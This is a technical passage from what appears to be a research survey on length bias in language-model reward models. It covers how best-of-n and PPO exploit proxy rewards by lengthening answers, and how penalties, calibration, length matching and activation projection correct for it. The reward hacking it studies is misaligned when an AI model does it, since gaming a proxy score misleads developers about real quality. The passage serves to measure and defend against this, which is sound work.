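The following model is an illustration, not a fit to data. Suppose that selection improves the content of the returned answer by 0.6 quality points for each unit of the expected maximum, $m_n$. The answer also gets longer in proportion to $m_n$. A few extra words do little harm, but each additional word does more harm than the one before, so the cost grows with the square of the extra length. If that cost is $0.1\,m_n^2$, true quality is

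$$Q = 0.6\,m_n - 0.1\,m_n^2.$$

| n | $m_n$ | Gain in content | Cost of extra length | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | 2.56 | 1.82 | 0.74 |

The slope is $0.6 - 0.2\,m_n$, so quality peaks at $m_n = 3$, between n = 400 and n = 500. Substituting the earlier approximation $m_n \approx 1.3\,d$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, gives

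$$Q \approx d\,(0.78 - 0.17\,d),$$

which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' $d(\alpha - \beta d)$.

In the model, the loss of quality due to length also depends heavily on the within-prompt correlation between reward and length. The extra length is $\rho\,\sigma_L m_n$, so the quality lost to it is proportional to $\rho^2$. In the earlier example of 200-word answers with a standard deviation of 60 words, a correlation of 0.6 adds 36 words per unit of $m_n$, and quality peaks when the returned answers are 108 words longer than average. With a correlation of 0.17 and the same harm per extra word, the loss at n = 1,000 would be only 0.08, and quality would not peak until $m_n$ was about 37, which no feasible number of samples could reach. For quality to peak at $m_n = 3$ again, extra words would have to do about 12 times as much harm.

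If the model is roughly right, length could explain a decline for reward models like those Singhal and colleagues trained in 2023, whose correlations were 0.55 to 0.72. It's a much less likely explanation for newer reward models with correlations near 0.1.

The matching formula is weak evidence that length causes the decline. The curve would be identical if selection made answers more confident in proportion to $m_n$ and the harm from overconfidence grew with its square. Many smooth curves that rise and then fall also look roughly quadratic over a limited range. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted two formulas to the win rates of models trained on preference data. A quadratic in $d$ had about the same error as the logarithmic formula that Gao and colleagues use for reinforcement learning, so the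 quality of the fit can't identify the cause of the decline.

It would be more informative to check whether the decline in judged quality disappears when length is held fixed. The BiasReducer experiment can't test this, because judged quality did not clearly fall between n = 16 and n = 256.

### Reward gains among answers of similar length

Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, but in reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n sampling. They trained language models with a common algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), and sorted the answers from before and after training into 20-token length bins. Within each bin, they calculated how much the average reward had risen, then averaged these increases, giving more weight to bins with more answers. If answers of 100 to 119 tokens score no higher after training than before, the increase for that bin is zero, even if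 many answers have moved into longer, higher-scoring bins.

The first two columns of figures show what share of the total reward gain remained within bins. The last column is a prediction for best-of-n, calculated from the earlier result that length accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the gain, using the correlations for the same three data sets.

| Data set | Standard PPO | PPO with a stronger KL penalty | Predicted for best-of-n |
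|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 15% | 48% |
| Stack | 53% | 57% | 70% |
| RLCD | 27% | 19% | 55% |

On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bins of similar length. The second figure is based on few comparable answers, because PPO made answers so much longer that their lengths barely overlapped with those from the original model. Stack had the same problem, so the researchers also trained models with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept them closer to the original model. With the stronger penalty, most of the WebGPT gain still came from longer answers.

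Best-of-n would probably depend less on length than PPO did, since it can't return an answer longer than its longest candidate. This is consistent with the predictions, in which a larger share of the gain is unrelated to length on all three data sets. But the predictions assume a linear relation and normal distributions, and no one has checked them by sorting best-of-n answers into length bins.

These shares also describe the proxy reward, so they can't show whether longer answers lowered true quality. The panel of simulated annotators judged that quality improved, even on WebGPT, where nearly all the reward gain came with extra length. It preferred the PPO models' answers to ordinary ones 58% of the time on WebGPT and Stack and 63% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues warn that the panel may itself favour length, although it showed no preference for the longest of eight WebGPT answers.

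A different test in the same paper comes closer to showing harm from length. Removing the KL penalty from the target-length training described earlier raised the average length on WebGPT from 118 to 167 tokens and lowered the win rate from 56% to 53%. On RLCD, the average length rose from 98 to 163 tokens and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. On Stack, neither length nor win rate changed much.

The toy model assumes this pattern, but the extra tokens may not be the cause. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty also discourages repetitive text, so removing it could have made the answers both longer and worse.

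### Penalising length during training

Rafailov and colleagues studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rate typically rose and then fell, much as the gold reward does under best-of-n.

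They then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model again with a penalty on length. The win rate still fell, although the penalty should have removed most of the decline if longer summaries were the main cause. They write that the penalty "might even exacerbate" overoptimisation. The penalised model did better once they adjusted the win rates for length, but at small KL divergences it did worse than the standard model.

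They also measured how well a summary's length predicted the increase in its probability after training. Length was a better predictor for the smallest model, and for all three sizes when the limit on KL divergence was tight. So dependence on length was strongest when the models had diverged least, whereas quality declined when they diverged further. This is evidence against length as the main cause of the decline, but it isn't decisive, because the correlation could have weakened as other features became more important, even while the summaries kept getting longer.

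The experiment is good evidence that length was not the only cause of overoptimisation in this setting. It can't show how much of the overoptimisation was due to length, because the researchers tried the penalty on only one size of model, and a penalty may reduce the use of length without eliminating it. They did not test best-of-n, and neither did Singhal and colleagues in their analysis of length bins.

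Growing length may also be a symptom of overoptimisation rather than its cause. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that answers from models trained with PPO approached the maximum length the model could generate. The paper's remedy restrained length although it includes no length control. If a reward model gives unreliable scores to all kinds of unusual answers, optimisation may make answers longer and worse at the same time, without the added length causing most of the decline in quality.

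### Gold models and judges that favour length

A gold model with a length bias can hide the harm from longer answers. If the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments gave long answers undeserved credit, they could detect harm from length only where the proxy rewarded length more than the gold model did. They acknowledge the more general limitation that their method leaves out any overoptimisation caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

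The toy model shows how far a judge's length bias could shift the peak in judged quality, even when the answers are the same. Suppose a judge adds $0.2\,m_n$ points for the extra length. Judged quality is then $0.8\,m_n - 0.1\,m_n^2$, which peaks at $m_n = 4$, or about n = 19,000. At n = 1,000, judged quality is 1.54 and still rising, although true quality has already passed its peak. A researcher who stopped there would report no overoptimisation. If the judge instead subtracted $0.2\,m_n$ points, judged quality would peak at $m_n = 2$, or about n = 27.

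Some of a judge's preference for length may be justified. To the extent that the extra $0.2\,m_n$ reflects better explanations, it should count as true quality, and the later peak is correct.

The length-controlled win rate corrects for part of this bias by removing the credit that the judge gives for length alone, which is the extra $0.2\,m_n$ in the toy model.

But the adjustment can also hide a real decline. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted influence on the judge, and their regression has a single length term for each model. If the judge scores bloated answers lower for good reason, setting that term to zero can remove this penalty too. In the toy model, a perfect adjustment would remove both the bonus and the cost of length, leaving $0.6\,m_n$, which never falls. That would be correct for answers of equal length, but users receive the longer ones.

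A decline in win rate that remains after controlling for length suggests a cause other than length. Even without such a decline, the returned answers may have become too long. Reporting both the raw and length-controlled win rates helps, but the difference between them doesn't measure how much of the overoptimisation is due to length, because it mixes the judge's bias with the real benefits and costs of length.

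The adjustment is also incomplete. Dubois and colleagues gave the same concise and detailed instructions to a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Length control raised its win rate from 9.4% to 21.6% with the concise instruction and from 23.2% to 33.8% with the detailed one. The gap between the two shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, although it became much smaller relative to the win rates. The remaining gap could come from better content or from bias that the regression missed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) says it is unclear whether models can still exploit length-controlled scores.

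### An experiment that could measure length's share

A direct test would need a reward model for which quality clearly declines at large n, and enough candidates per prompt to get past the peak. In the toy model, quality falls by less than 1% between the peak and n = 1,000, so the test might need tens of thousands of candidates per prompt. With a weaker reward model, quality would probably peak sooner, and fewer candidates would be needed.

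The measure of true quality must not give undeserved credit for length. For mathematics problems, researchers can check the final answer, although this ignores the time readers waste on padding. For open-ended prompts, they would need human ratings or a judge tested for length bias. They could test the judge on padded answers, as in the verbosity test from *One Bias After Another*.

The researchers would then select answers in three ways for each value of n:

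1. Ordinary best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n candidates.
2. For the fixed-length version, they draw a target length from the model's ordinary answers to that prompt, then return the highest-scoring of n candidates close to that length. The average length stays about the same as n grows.
3. For comparison, they pick a random candidate about as long as the ordinary best-of-n winner. This shows how good answers of that length are without selection by reward.

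If true quality fell by 0.20 points between the peak and the largest n under ordinary best-of-n, but by only 0.05 over the same range in the fixed-length version, length would account for about three-quarters of the decline. If quality fell equally in both, length would not be the cause. If the random candidates are as good as ordinary answers, long answers are not generally worse for that prompt.

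Fixing the length could also shift selection towards another flaw. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends measuring confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as length, and repeating such tests with at least two language models. If answers became overconfident only in the fixed-length version, part of that version's 0.05-point decline would be a side effect of fixing the length, and the calculation would understate length's share of the overoptimisation.

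Researchers could check the result by cutting each ordinary best-of-n winner to a typical length while keeping its facts and reasoning. Readers would then rate both versions without knowing which was the original. If the shorter versions were rated higher, the difference would show how much harm the extra words had done.

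## Reranking with a length penalty, a calibrated score or matched lengths

A developer who finds a length bias can correct the scores without retraining the reward model. Most such corrections need only the score and length of each candidate. Six invented answers to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" show how these corrections work.

| Answer | Content | Words | Quality | Score |
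|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One method, in brief | 60 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | The same method, less clearly | 100 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | Two methods, step by step | 140 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | One method, given twice | 180 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | The same two methods as answer 3, after a long introduction | 240 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | Many methods, some of which don't work | 300 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

Each score is the quality plus a bonus of 0.5 points per 100 words. Best-of-6 returns answer 5, although answer 3 is better and 100 words shorter. The correlation between score and length is 0.69, even though quality falls slightly with length in this set. The developer sees only the lengths and scores.

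### A fixed penalty per word

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every word:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,L(y),$$

where $L(y)$ is the length of answer $y$ and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is below 0.2 points per 100 words, answer 5 still wins. Between 0.2 and 1.0, answer 3 wins. Above 1.0, the winner is answer 1, which is short and leaves out the second method. A penalty of 0.5 cancels the bonus exactly, but a developer doesn't need to be that accurate here because answer 3 is well ahead of the others in quality.

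There are two common-sense ways to choose $\lambda$. A developer with trusted quality ratings for some prompts can try several values and keep the one that selects the best answers. Without ratings, the developer can choose the value that makes the penalised score uncorrelated with length:

$$\lambda = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_L},$$

where $\rho$ is the within-prompt correlation between reward and length, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_L$ are the standard deviations of the rewards and lengths. For the six answers this gives 0.36 points per 100 words, which selects answer 3. It is less than the true bonus of 0.5 because the longer answers in this set are slightly worse, which hides part of the bonus.

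A single value of $\lambda$ doesn't work everywhere because all three quantities on the right of the formula change from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma_r$ also depends on the reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, or about 0.6 points per 100 English words. In the earlier example, answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, and the correlation is 0.17. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, this penalty is too strong, and best-of-64 would return answers of about 173 words. If they have a standard deviation of 5, it is too weak, and the returned answers would average about 214 words, compared with 224 without a penalty.

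Reward models often score answers on very different scales. *One Bias After Another* reports that the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 was 2.8 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 20.2 points for one of the Skywork models.

The penalty that Huang and colleagues tested had mixed results. They applied it to 33 reward models on the 2,985 pairs of answers in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The models' average absolute correlation between score and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. Some models began to score shorter answers higher, while others hardly changed.

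They also told the same language models to answer concisely, in detail or normally, had eight reward models judge the answers, and measured how much the win rates varied. After the penalty, this variation ranged from 12% for one reward model to 38% for another. The penalty had been more useful on RewardBench, where about 60% of the pairs differ in length by less than 600 characters. In the AlpacaEval data, fewer than 40% do, so the same $\lambda$ had a larger effect.

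### Standardising within the candidate set

Differences in scale disappear if the developer measures both score and length in standard deviations from the average for that prompt:

$$s_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r} - \kappa\,\frac{L_i-\bar L}{\sigma_L}.$$

For the six answers, any $\kappa$ between 0.38 and 1.90 selects answer 3. Multiplying every score by ten would leave this range unchanged.

However, standardising doesn't adapt the penalty to the strength of the bias. If score and length are uncorrelated for some prompt, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 creates a correlation of −0.45 between the penalised score and length. Standardising can also exaggerate tiny differences in length. When all the candidates have between 98 and 102 words, dividing by a small $\sigma_L$ turns a difference of two words into a substantial penalty. A developer could avoid this by setting a minimum for $\sigma_L$.

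Setting $\kappa$ to the within-prompt correlation, 0.69 in the example, removes the correlation exactly. But an estimate from a few candidates is imprecise. If the true correlation is 0.10, the standard error is about 0.26 with 16 candidates and 0.13 with 64, so the estimate could easily have the wrong sign. This imprecision does little harm by itself, since fitting a slope to pure noise removes only about 1/(n−1) of the variation in scores. More seriously, on prompts where longer answers really are better, this choice of $\kappa$ removes an advantage they should keep.

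### A penalty on short answers

A length term can also favour longer answers. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) subtracted $c/L$ from the reward, where $L$ is the length in tokens. With $c = 20$, a 20-token answer loses 1 point, a 100-token answer loses 0.2 and a 200-token answer loses 0.1, so the term mainly penalises very short answers. Answer 5 still scores highest of the six answers when this term is applied with length counted in words instead of tokens.

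They sampled 128 answers of up to 256 tokens to each prompt and tried five reward models on three data sets. For each combination, they chose $c$ on 1,000 separate prompts. The selected answers won 49.9% to 54.8% of comparisons with ordinary best-of-128, averaging 51.3%. The two largest gains came from reward models that had much room for improvement, since their scores correlated with the judge's at only 0.09 and 0.14.

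The judge was another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, which weakens the evidence. Huang and colleagues found a strong length bias in eight of the ten reward models they tested, including Eurus-RM-7B. Some of the gains may therefore have come from selecting longer answers, which this judge tends to score higher. The best value of $c$ ranged from 0.0001 to 20, although Ichihara and colleagues report that the results were not very sensitive to it.

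### Subtracting the reward that length predicts

A linear penalty assumes that every extra word raises the reward by the same amount. Another option is to estimate the average reward at each length by regression and subtract it from each answer's score, so an answer gets credit only for scoring higher than usual for its length.

A straight line fitted to the six answers' scores rises by 0.36 points per 100 words. Answer 3 scores 0.49 above the line, answer 5 scores 0.33 above it, and the other four are below it, so best-of-6 by this corrected score returns answer 3. With a straight line, the method is identical to a linear penalty with $\lambda$ set by the formula, but a curve can also correct for a length bonus that levels off, as Zhao and colleagues found in other reward models.

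Huang and colleagues fit the curve to answers from many prompts. They assume that the measured reward is the true reward plus a bias that depends only on length and changes gradually with it. The fit also requires enough answers of every length. Their most questionable assumption is that long and short answers are equally good on average, so that any difference in their average scores is bias.

The simplest version of their method averages the scores of all answers within a set distance in length. But a narrow window contains few answers, and a wide one averages over lengths with different bonuses. Their preferred version, locally weighted regression, works as follows for an answer of length $L_i$:

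1. Take a fixed fraction of the scored answers, those closest to $L_i$ in length.
2. Give each of them the weight $\big(1-(d_j/d_{\max})^3\big)^3$, where $d_j$ is its difference in length from $L_i$ and $d_{\max}$ is the largest such difference in the group. An answer of exactly the same length has a weight of 1, and the most distant one has a weight of 0.
3. Fit a straight line through the weighted points and read off its value at $L_i$. This is the reward that length predicts.
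4. Repeat the fit several times with less weight on answers whose scores are far from the curve, so that a few strange scores don't distort it.
5. Subtract the predicted reward from the answer's score.

The method needs no human labels, and a few hundred scored answers can be enough to fit the curve. One processor can calibrate 300,000 scores in about 30 seconds.

If the fitted curve for the wine-stain example rose by 0.5 points per 100 words, subtracting it would remove the length bonus exactly and leave the answers ranked by quality. If the curve rose by more than 1.0 points per 100 words, answer 1 would win.

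### The gain of 3.11 points

The best-known result for this method is an average gain of 3.11 percentage points in RewardBench accuracy across 33 reward models, from a version that applies the linear penalty and then calibrates the result. Calibration alone gained about 2.9 points. In theory, the penalty should make no difference, because the local linear fits remove any linear term exactly, so the extra 0.2 points probably come from implementation details. The combined version lowered accuracy for four of the 33 models, by at most about one point.

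After calibration alone, the average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.02, much lower than after the linear penalty. The results were also more consistent when the eight reward models scored answers written under different instructions. The measure of win-rate variation was between 9% and 12% for all eight.

RewardBench favours methods that lower the scores of long answers. Always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on the benchmark overall, and about 90% of the time on its "Chat Hard" part. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the correction by a constant, accuracy was highest at 1.4, more than enough to remove the correlation with length. Some of the 3.11-point gain may therefore reflect how the benchmark was built. However, reward models with a stronger preference for length gained more, as one would expect if the method removes bias.

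The same approach works for formatting. Calibrating for the number of lists instead of length improved accuracy by about 1.9 points. Calibrating for length and formatting together gained 2.6 points, less than calibrating for length alone. The researchers suggest this may be because length and formatting are correlated.

None of these tests is a best-of-n experiment. Each RewardBench comparison is between two answers, often written by different models, and accuracy on these pairs doesn't show what happens when a reward model scores 64 similar candidates and the highest-scoring one is selected.

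### Choosing among answers of similar length

Length-matched selection leaves the scores unchanged and restricts which candidates can be selected. A length cap, for example, excludes answers above a set limit. It doesn't correct length bias among the answers it allows, so in the wine-stain example a 200-word cap selects answer 3, but a 250-word cap selects answer 5.

Another method is to set a target length and return the highest-scoring candidate close to it. With a target of 160 words (the median of the six lengths) and a margin of 40 words either way, only answers 3 and 4 are eligible, and the method returns answer 3, which has the higher score. With a target of 210 words, it returns answer 5 instead. A sensible target for a question about a stain would be far too short for a travel plan. Using the median length of the candidates adjusts the target to each prompt, but relies on the language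 model usually writing answers of about the right length.

A developer can also sort the candidates into bins by length. If the six answers are paired this way, answers 1, 3 and 5 score highest in their bins, and the developer needs a second rule to choose among them. Returning the one with the highest score would be the same as ordinary best-of-6. Choosing a bin at random keeps the average length about the same as n grows, but sometimes returns a worse answer. The developer can also choose the answer that is furthest above the average score of its bin. The leads are 0.05, 0.35 and 0.15 points, so answer 3 wins. This rule is a crude form of regression that predicts the same score for every answer in a bin.

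All of these methods reduce the number of candidates that compete with one another. The table shows the effect at n = 64 if lengths are normally distributed and the eligible candidates are otherwise typical. Its values are calculated from the expected maximum, not measured in experiments.

| Rule | Candidates left | Expected maximum | Compared with 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 64 | 2.34 | 100% |
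| Cap one standard deviation above the mean length | 54 | 2.28 | 97% |
| Within half a standard deviation of the mean length | 24 | 1.95 | 83% |
| One of four bins of equal size | 16 | 1.77 | 76% |

To have 64 eligible candidates again, the developer would have to generate about 167 answers for the third rule and 256 for the last. A cap takes less compute to apply, because the developer can stop generating an answer as soon as it exceeds the cap.

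This loss can be larger than the loss from the bias itself. In the earlier split of the reward into length and quality, a reward model with a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 gets 98.5% of the possible improvement in quality without correction. Selecting only within half a standard deviation of the mean length would get about 83%. Even at a correlation of 0.6, where the uncorrected score gets 80%, selecting within that range would be only slightly better.

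Matching lengths makes most sense when long answers are themselves a problem, for instance because users have to read them on a phone. In the example where answers average 200 words and the correlation between length and reward is 0.6, ordinary best-of-64 adds 84 words. Choosing only among answers within 30 words of the mean would reduce this increase to about 7 words, and a cap of 260 words would reduce it to about 25.

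Regression keeps all 64 candidates in competition, so it loses much less than length matching if the estimated curve is right. Length matching doesn't need a curve and works for any reward scale. Because it compares candidates within a narrow range of lengths, an error in how the reward model treats length can do only limited damage.

### Removing a length direction from the reward model

*One Bias After Another* proposes correcting length bias inside the reward model, without retraining it. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers called activations. The method looks for a direction in these activations that distinguishes long answers from short ones, and removes it before the model computes the score.

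To find the direction, they average the activations for a set of long answers, do the same for a set of short answers, and subtract the second average from the first. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction $p$. If $h$ is the list of activations for some answer, the corrected list is

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

The product $p\cdot h$ measures how far the activations extend in the length direction. The formula sets this product to zero and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged, an operation called projection.

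Suppose that the last step is a weighted sum of the activations, $r = w\cdot h$, as it is in many reward models. The corrected reward is then

$$r' = r - (w\cdot p)(p\cdot h).$$

The projection resembles a length penalty, with $w\cdot p$ as the penalty and $p\cdot h$ in place of the word count. If the reward model is biased towards short answers, $w\cdot p$ is negative and the projection raises the scores of long ones, so the developer doesn't need to know the direction of the bias. The reward model's weights also determine the size of the correction, so it doesn't have to be tuned.

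For the six answers, suppose $w\cdot p$ is 0.5 and the values of $p\cdot h$ are 0.5, 0.9, 1.3, 2.0, 2.2 and 3.1. These values roughly follow the word count, but answer 4 has a higher value than its 180 words suggest because the reward model also responds to its repetition. The corrected scores are 1.25, 0.95, 1.65, 0.60, 1.40 and 0.65, so answer 3 wins.

The researchers first tested the projection on padded math solutions, using the verbosity test described earlier. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one when the correct solution was concise and when it was verbose.

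| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The gap between concise and verbose solutions shrank for all five models, whichever kind it had favored. For DeBERTa, the projection removed an undeserved advantage and left accuracy near chance. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was small and not statistically significant. On RewardBench 2, the five models' average accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the largest losses for DeBERTa (2.2 points) and AllenAI-Llama-8B (1.9 points).

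A single direction doesn't always capture everything a model represents about length. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell long answers from short ones using the activations, then measured how often it ranked a random long answer above a random short one (50% by chance). After they removed one direction, that rate fell from 99.6% to 50.9% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 100% to 77% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

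### Calibration and projection in best-of-64

The same paper compares the projection with Huang and colleagues' calibration in best-of-n selection. For the AlpacaEval test, the researchers fitted both methods on 293 prompts. They built a new length direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote to each prompt, because a direction built from mathematics problems may not suit open-ended questions. They then used each reward model to choose among 64 candidates for each of 512 other prompts.

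The first three numeric columns give the average within-prompt correlation between reward and length. The last two give length-controlled win rates against the answers the same reward model selected without correction, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | No correction | Calibration | Projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.43% | 54.42% |
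| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.65% | 46.23% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.07% | 51.48% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.24% | 51.69% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.19% | 51.76% |

Calibration reduced the average absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended, but the average absolute within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. Projection reduced the within-prompt correlation to 0.035. The average win rate was 49.71% with calibration and 51.12% with projection.

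Calibration made the within-prompt correlation negative, or more negative, for four of the five models. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B changed the most, from 0.088 to −0.228. In the example of 200-word answers, the first correlation lengthens the best-of-64 answer by about 12 words and the second shortens it by 32. This model's win rate still rose slightly, so a large correction in length doesn't necessarily make the selected answers worse.

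Projection almost eliminated the correlation with length on AllenAI-Llama-8B, but its win rate of 46.23% was significantly below 50% and lower than with calibration. This model began with only a slight preference for shorter answers, so there was little bias to remove. The length direction may also have contained information about quality, which would fit the model's loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. For Skywork-Llama-8B, calibration brought the correlation closer to zero than projection did, but projection had the higher win rate.

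A second test used GSM8K, where the researchers could check the answers. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The researchers fitted both corrections on 512 problems and tested them on another 807.

| Reward model | Correlation, no correction | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, projection | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, calibration | Accuracy, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
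| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Average | – | – | – | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

The average improvement from projection comes entirely from DeBERTa, the one model with a substantial length bias on these problems. The other four models averaged 69.4% both before and after projection. Projection slightly lowered accuracy for AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, by the equivalent of one or two problems out of 807, and it did worse than calibration on Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. This is reassuring, because a correction should change little when there is little bias to correct.

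AllenAI-Llama-8B did 3.6 points worse with calibration, a loss of about 29 problems. The model had almost no within-prompt length bias on GSM8K before calibration, so the correction introduced one.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites these losses as failures that would count as successes in a pooled test. It concludes that they are either overcorrection or bias substitution, depending on whether the selected answers also changed in ways the tests did not measure, such as in confidence. The two papers share several researchers and the same experimental figures, so the second isn't an independent replication.

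### Why pooled calibration can overcorrect

The calibration curve comes from answers to many prompts together, so its slope combines the relation between reward and length within prompts with the relation between different prompts' average rewards and lengths. For a straight line and equal numbers of answers per prompt, the pooled slope is

$$b_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sigma_w^2\,b_w + \sigma_b^2\,b_b}{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2}.$$

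Here $b_w$ is the slope within prompts and $b_b$ is the slope between prompts. The standard deviations of length within and between prompts are $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$. When average lengths differ greatly between prompts, the pooled slope is mostly $b_b$, and $b_b$ doesn't affect which candidate best-of-n selects.

Suppose the six answers about the wine stain belong to a collection in which lengths vary by 80 words within prompts and 160 words between them. The slope within prompts is 0.36 points per 100 words, as it is for the six answers. Between prompts it is 1.4, because the reward model happens to give high scores to recipes and travel plans, which are long. The pooled slope is then

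$$0.2\times 0.36 + 0.8\times 1.4 \approx 1.19.$$

Subtracting 1.19 points per 100 words makes the pooled correlation between score and length zero. But among the six answers, the correlation changes from 0.69 to −0.91, so the adjusted score favors short answers more strongly than the original favored long ones, and answer 1 scores highest.

The slope that remains within prompts after calibration is

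$$b_w - b_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2}\,(b_w-b_b),$$

so it can have either sign. On AlpacaEval it was negative for four reward models, which is what happens when $b_b$ is larger than $b_w$. On GSM8K it was positive for all five. For the four newer models, whose within-prompt correlations were close to zero, this implies that the calibration curve sloped downwards. A likely explanation is that harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores. Subtracting a downward slope then gives a bonus to longer solutions of the same problem, even though length had hardly affected the choice before.

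Projection partly avoids this problem because the researchers built the length direction from two long and two short answers to every AlpacaEval prompt. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancelled whatever the answers to a prompt had in common, leaving only differences between answers to the same prompt.

A developer could apply the same idea to calibration by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve. Each point would then show how an answer differs from others to the same prompt. In the invented collection, the fitted slope would be 0.36 instead of 1.19, and answer 3 would win. *One Bias After Another* tested only the pooled version of calibration. Its results are good evidence against fitting a single curve across prompts, but they can't show whether removing a direction from the activations is better than subtracting a well-fitted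 curve from the scores.

A length correction fitted within prompts would still use a slope averaged across prompts. If the score rises with length for explanations and falls with length for yes-or-no questions, the two slopes could cancel, leaving both kinds of prompt uncorrected. A developer with enough scored answers could fit a separate curve for each kind of prompt, then check the within-prompt correlations for each kind.

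## Reward models changed to ignore length, and what can take its place

A length penalty or a calibration curve uses only an answer's score and length, so it can't distinguish padding from useful detail. Researchers have therefore also changed the reward model's design, training data, training loss or last layer. In several experiments, such changes shortened the answers that best-of-n returned without lowering their judged quality. But a score that depends less on length may select more strongly for something else, such as a confident tone, and few best-of-n experiments have checked for this.

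### Separate outputs for length and quality

An early design, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Both are trained on the same activations, and their sum has to predict which answer annotators preferred. Another loss term pushes the length output to correlate with answer length and the quality output to be uncorrelated with it. After training, the developer discards the length output and scores answers with the quality output.

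In the wine-stain example, answer 5 scores 2.5, of which 1.3 is quality and 1.2 is the bonus for its 240 words. If the two outputs separated these parts perfectly, the quality output would score answer 5 at 1.3 and answer 3 at 1.6, so answer 3 would win. The length output is useful during training because it can account for labels that depend on length. A reward model with a single output could not both fit those labels and ignore length.

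The quality output can still depend on length along a curve, because a correlation of zero rules out only a linear relation.

Chen and colleagues designed ODIN for reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues later tested it in best-of-8, alongside a method of their own.

### Comparisons that length can't predict

A developer can also keep the standard design and add training comparisons where length doesn't help. The robust reward model of Liu and colleagues trains on extra comparisons that include answers borrowed from other prompts. An answer to the right prompt beats a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers count as a tie. For example, if the prompt is about why leaves turn red, a 300-word soup recipe ties with a 50-word note about tomatoes. This trains the reward model not to score the recipe higher just because it is 250 words longer. In the best-of-8 and best-of-64 experiments described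 earlier, this model chose much shorter answers than a standard model of the same size.

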